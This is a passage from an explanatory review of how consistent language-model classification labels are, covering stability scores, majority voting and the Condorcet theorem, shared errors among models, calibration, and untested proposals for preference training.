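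Training 40 models takes a lot of computation, so Hamman and colleagues also devised a warning signal that needs only one. They make 30 slightly altered copies of an input's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The local stability score is the model's average confidence on these copies minus how much its confidence on them differs, on average, from its confidence on the original. If the model is 90% confident on the original, 90% on half of the copies and 50% on the other half, the score is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50.

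On the Adult data with 128 training examples, the stability score had an absolute correlation of 0.96 with disagreement between models, compared with 0.62 for ordinary confidence. On German Credit, it did slightly worse than ordinary confidence (0.54 against 0.57). In a larger set of hospital records, 20% of predictions had high confidence but a low stability score.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite this work as showing that fine-tuned versions of a model diverge in their sentiment labels, but Hamman and colleagues used no sentiment data. They also used supervised fine-tuning on at most 512 examples rather than RLHF. Results vary more by chance when training sets are small, so the figures may not apply to preference training on hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Testing this would require repeating the preference training with several seeds from the same starting checkpoint and comparing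 the resulting labels.

Comparing model versions requires a fixed set of labelled items from every class and several runs of each version. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 only on primes, so they could measure how often it missed a prime but not how often it called a composite number prime. As a result, a change in its default answer looked like a collapse in ability. Developers of commercial products depend on the provider to keep old versions available for comparison, and in 2023 OpenAI kept its dated snapshots for only a few months.

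### What a vote can repair

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues recommend voting as a remedy for several of these problems. A system could collect labels from repeated runs, different prompts, different models or several fine-tuned checkpoints, and return the most common one. The argument for this goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority decisions. If five voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

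10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

or about 84%. If all five always vote the same way, the majority is right 70% of the time, just like each voter alone. Voting therefore raises accuracy only to the extent that the voters make different errors.

Repeated runs of one model usually make similar errors because they draw from the same label probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 90% on 70 of 100 reviews and only 20% on the other 30. A single run is right 69% of the time on average. A vote of five runs is right 71% of the time, and a vote of very many runs is right 70% of the time, because it always returns the more probable label. The vote makes the labels much more stable but hardly more accurate. A user who can read the label probabilities can get the same stable labels from a single run. In the prime-number test, voting would only have confirmed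 the default answer.

Changing the input can make the errors more varied. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a system that uses audio of city council meetings to identify which speakers are members of the public. It ran one model on three kinds of input, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. A majority vote of the three was 87.7% accurate. Three classifiers with these accuracies and independent errors would have reached about 94%, so the vote achieved only about one eighth of the gain over the best single set-up that independence would have given.

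Other voting rules can trade one kind of error for another. Counting a speaker as a member of the public only when two of the set-ups agreed gave the highest precision, 93.0%. Accepting a yes from either of two set-ups gave the highest recall, 85.4%. When used for moderation, the first rule would reduce false alarms and the second would reduce misses.

In *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024) combined two small models, FinBERT and DistilRoBERTa, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to label the sentiment of financial texts. Taking a majority vote improved performance only marginally. They conclude that the models' judgements are not independent.

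Shared errors are a likely explanation, but the result does not prove it. Voting can also fail when the voters are independent but differ in accuracy. If one classifier is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, their majority vote is right 79% of the time, well below the best classifier alone. Lefort and colleagues also state that a majority vote should not beat its best member when independence fails, but this does not follow from the theorem. The council-meeting vote beat its best member by a point, even though all its votes came from one model.

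Counting shared errors directly would be a better test. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 20% of items would both be wrong on 4% of items if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on the same 15% of items, most of their errors are shared, and a vote can do little to correct them.

Voting over checkpoints has a similar limit. Late checkpoints from one RLHF run were trained against the same reward model, so they are likely to share any bias it gave them, just as the members of a reward model ensemble can share an error. Checkpoints from different seeds may vary more, but they too would inherit a preference the reward model learned from its data. If the run has passed the point of overoptimisation, most of the late checkpoints could be worse than an early one and would outvote it.

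### Votes on the quality of lessons

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, tested voting on a task where they could compare the models' judgements with a later outcome. They asked 16 language models to rate several aspects of teaching from transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons in the United States. They compared these ratings with trained experts' ratings and with how much the teacher's students learned over the year relative to expectations. Their main measure is how often two sets of ratings put a pair of lessons in the same order.

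The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' did not match student learning any better, and in many cases matched it worse. Agreement among models, or with experts, was therefore poor evidence that a rating reflected what students learned.

Hardy and Kim then tried two kinds of ensemble. One gave more weight to models that had done well on a test of teaching knowledge, and the other counted only cases in which three models gave the same rating. Neither improved agreement with student learning, and both often made it worse, especially for ratings of how teachers handled students' mistakes and behaviour. Requiring unanimous ratings seems to have concentrated the models' shared misconception of good teaching.

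The measure of learning is noisy and covers a year of teaching, while each transcript covers part of one lesson. Both problems lower agreement for every method, so they don't by themselves explain why the ensembles did worse than single models. But they make small differences between methods hard to interpret.

Switching models or prompts would not have helped much either. Hardy and Kim's central estimates are that the choice of model alone explained 7% of the variation in error and the choice of prompt 2%, although the prompt estimate is very uncertain. Much more of the variation came from how particular models or prompts handled particular transcripts. Hardy and Kim suspect that the models share errors because they learned from similar pre-training text, which contains very little real classroom talk. Similar preference training could also explain the shared errors, and the study does not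 separate the two explanations.

### Which recommendations have been tested

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues did not test any of their recommendations. Other researchers have tested some of them, with mixed results.

Their simplest advice is to set the temperature close to zero, but experiments by Atil and colleagues show that this does not guarantee identical answers, and some newer models do not offer the setting. The evidence on voting is weaker than their recommendation suggests. They cite the earlier study of financial sentiment as evidence of variation between runs, but leave its main result out of their discussion of voting.

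They also recommend calibrating the model's confidence. Temperature scaling often does this well, but it can make sampled labels less stable. If calibration lowers a label's probability from 95% to 76%, two sampled runs disagree 36% of the time instead of about 10%. A developer can get both stability and calibration by always returning the most probable label and reporting its calibrated probability.

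Monte Carlo dropout, another suggested method, switches off random parts of the model and measures how much its predictions change. Hamman and colleagues compared a version of it with their own score, local stability, on the Adult data. The dropout score had a correlation of 0.78 with disagreement between retrained models and took 102 minutes to evaluate, while local stability had a correlation of 0.96 and took 19 minutes. Both methods can identify items that need a human check, but neither makes the labels more stable.

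The proposals aimed at RLHF have the least evidence. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues suggest measuring how each round of reinforcement learning affects consistency before release, lowering the learning rate in a controlled way, and voting over checkpoints, but they report no trials of these methods. Leng, Damani and their colleagues tested rewards for honest confidence, which address a different problem. Their experiments measured accuracy and calibration, but not whether a model gives the same labels when asked again.

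The first of these proposals would be easy to test with open models. A developer could take the checkpoints before and after preference training, give both the same labelled reviews and prompt, and run each many times at the same temperature. If the most common label for a review differed more often between the checkpoints than between two batches of runs from one checkpoint, that training run had changed the labels. Repeating the preference training with other seeds would show whether the same labels change each time, which would suggest a bias in the reward, or different ones do, which would suggest chance.
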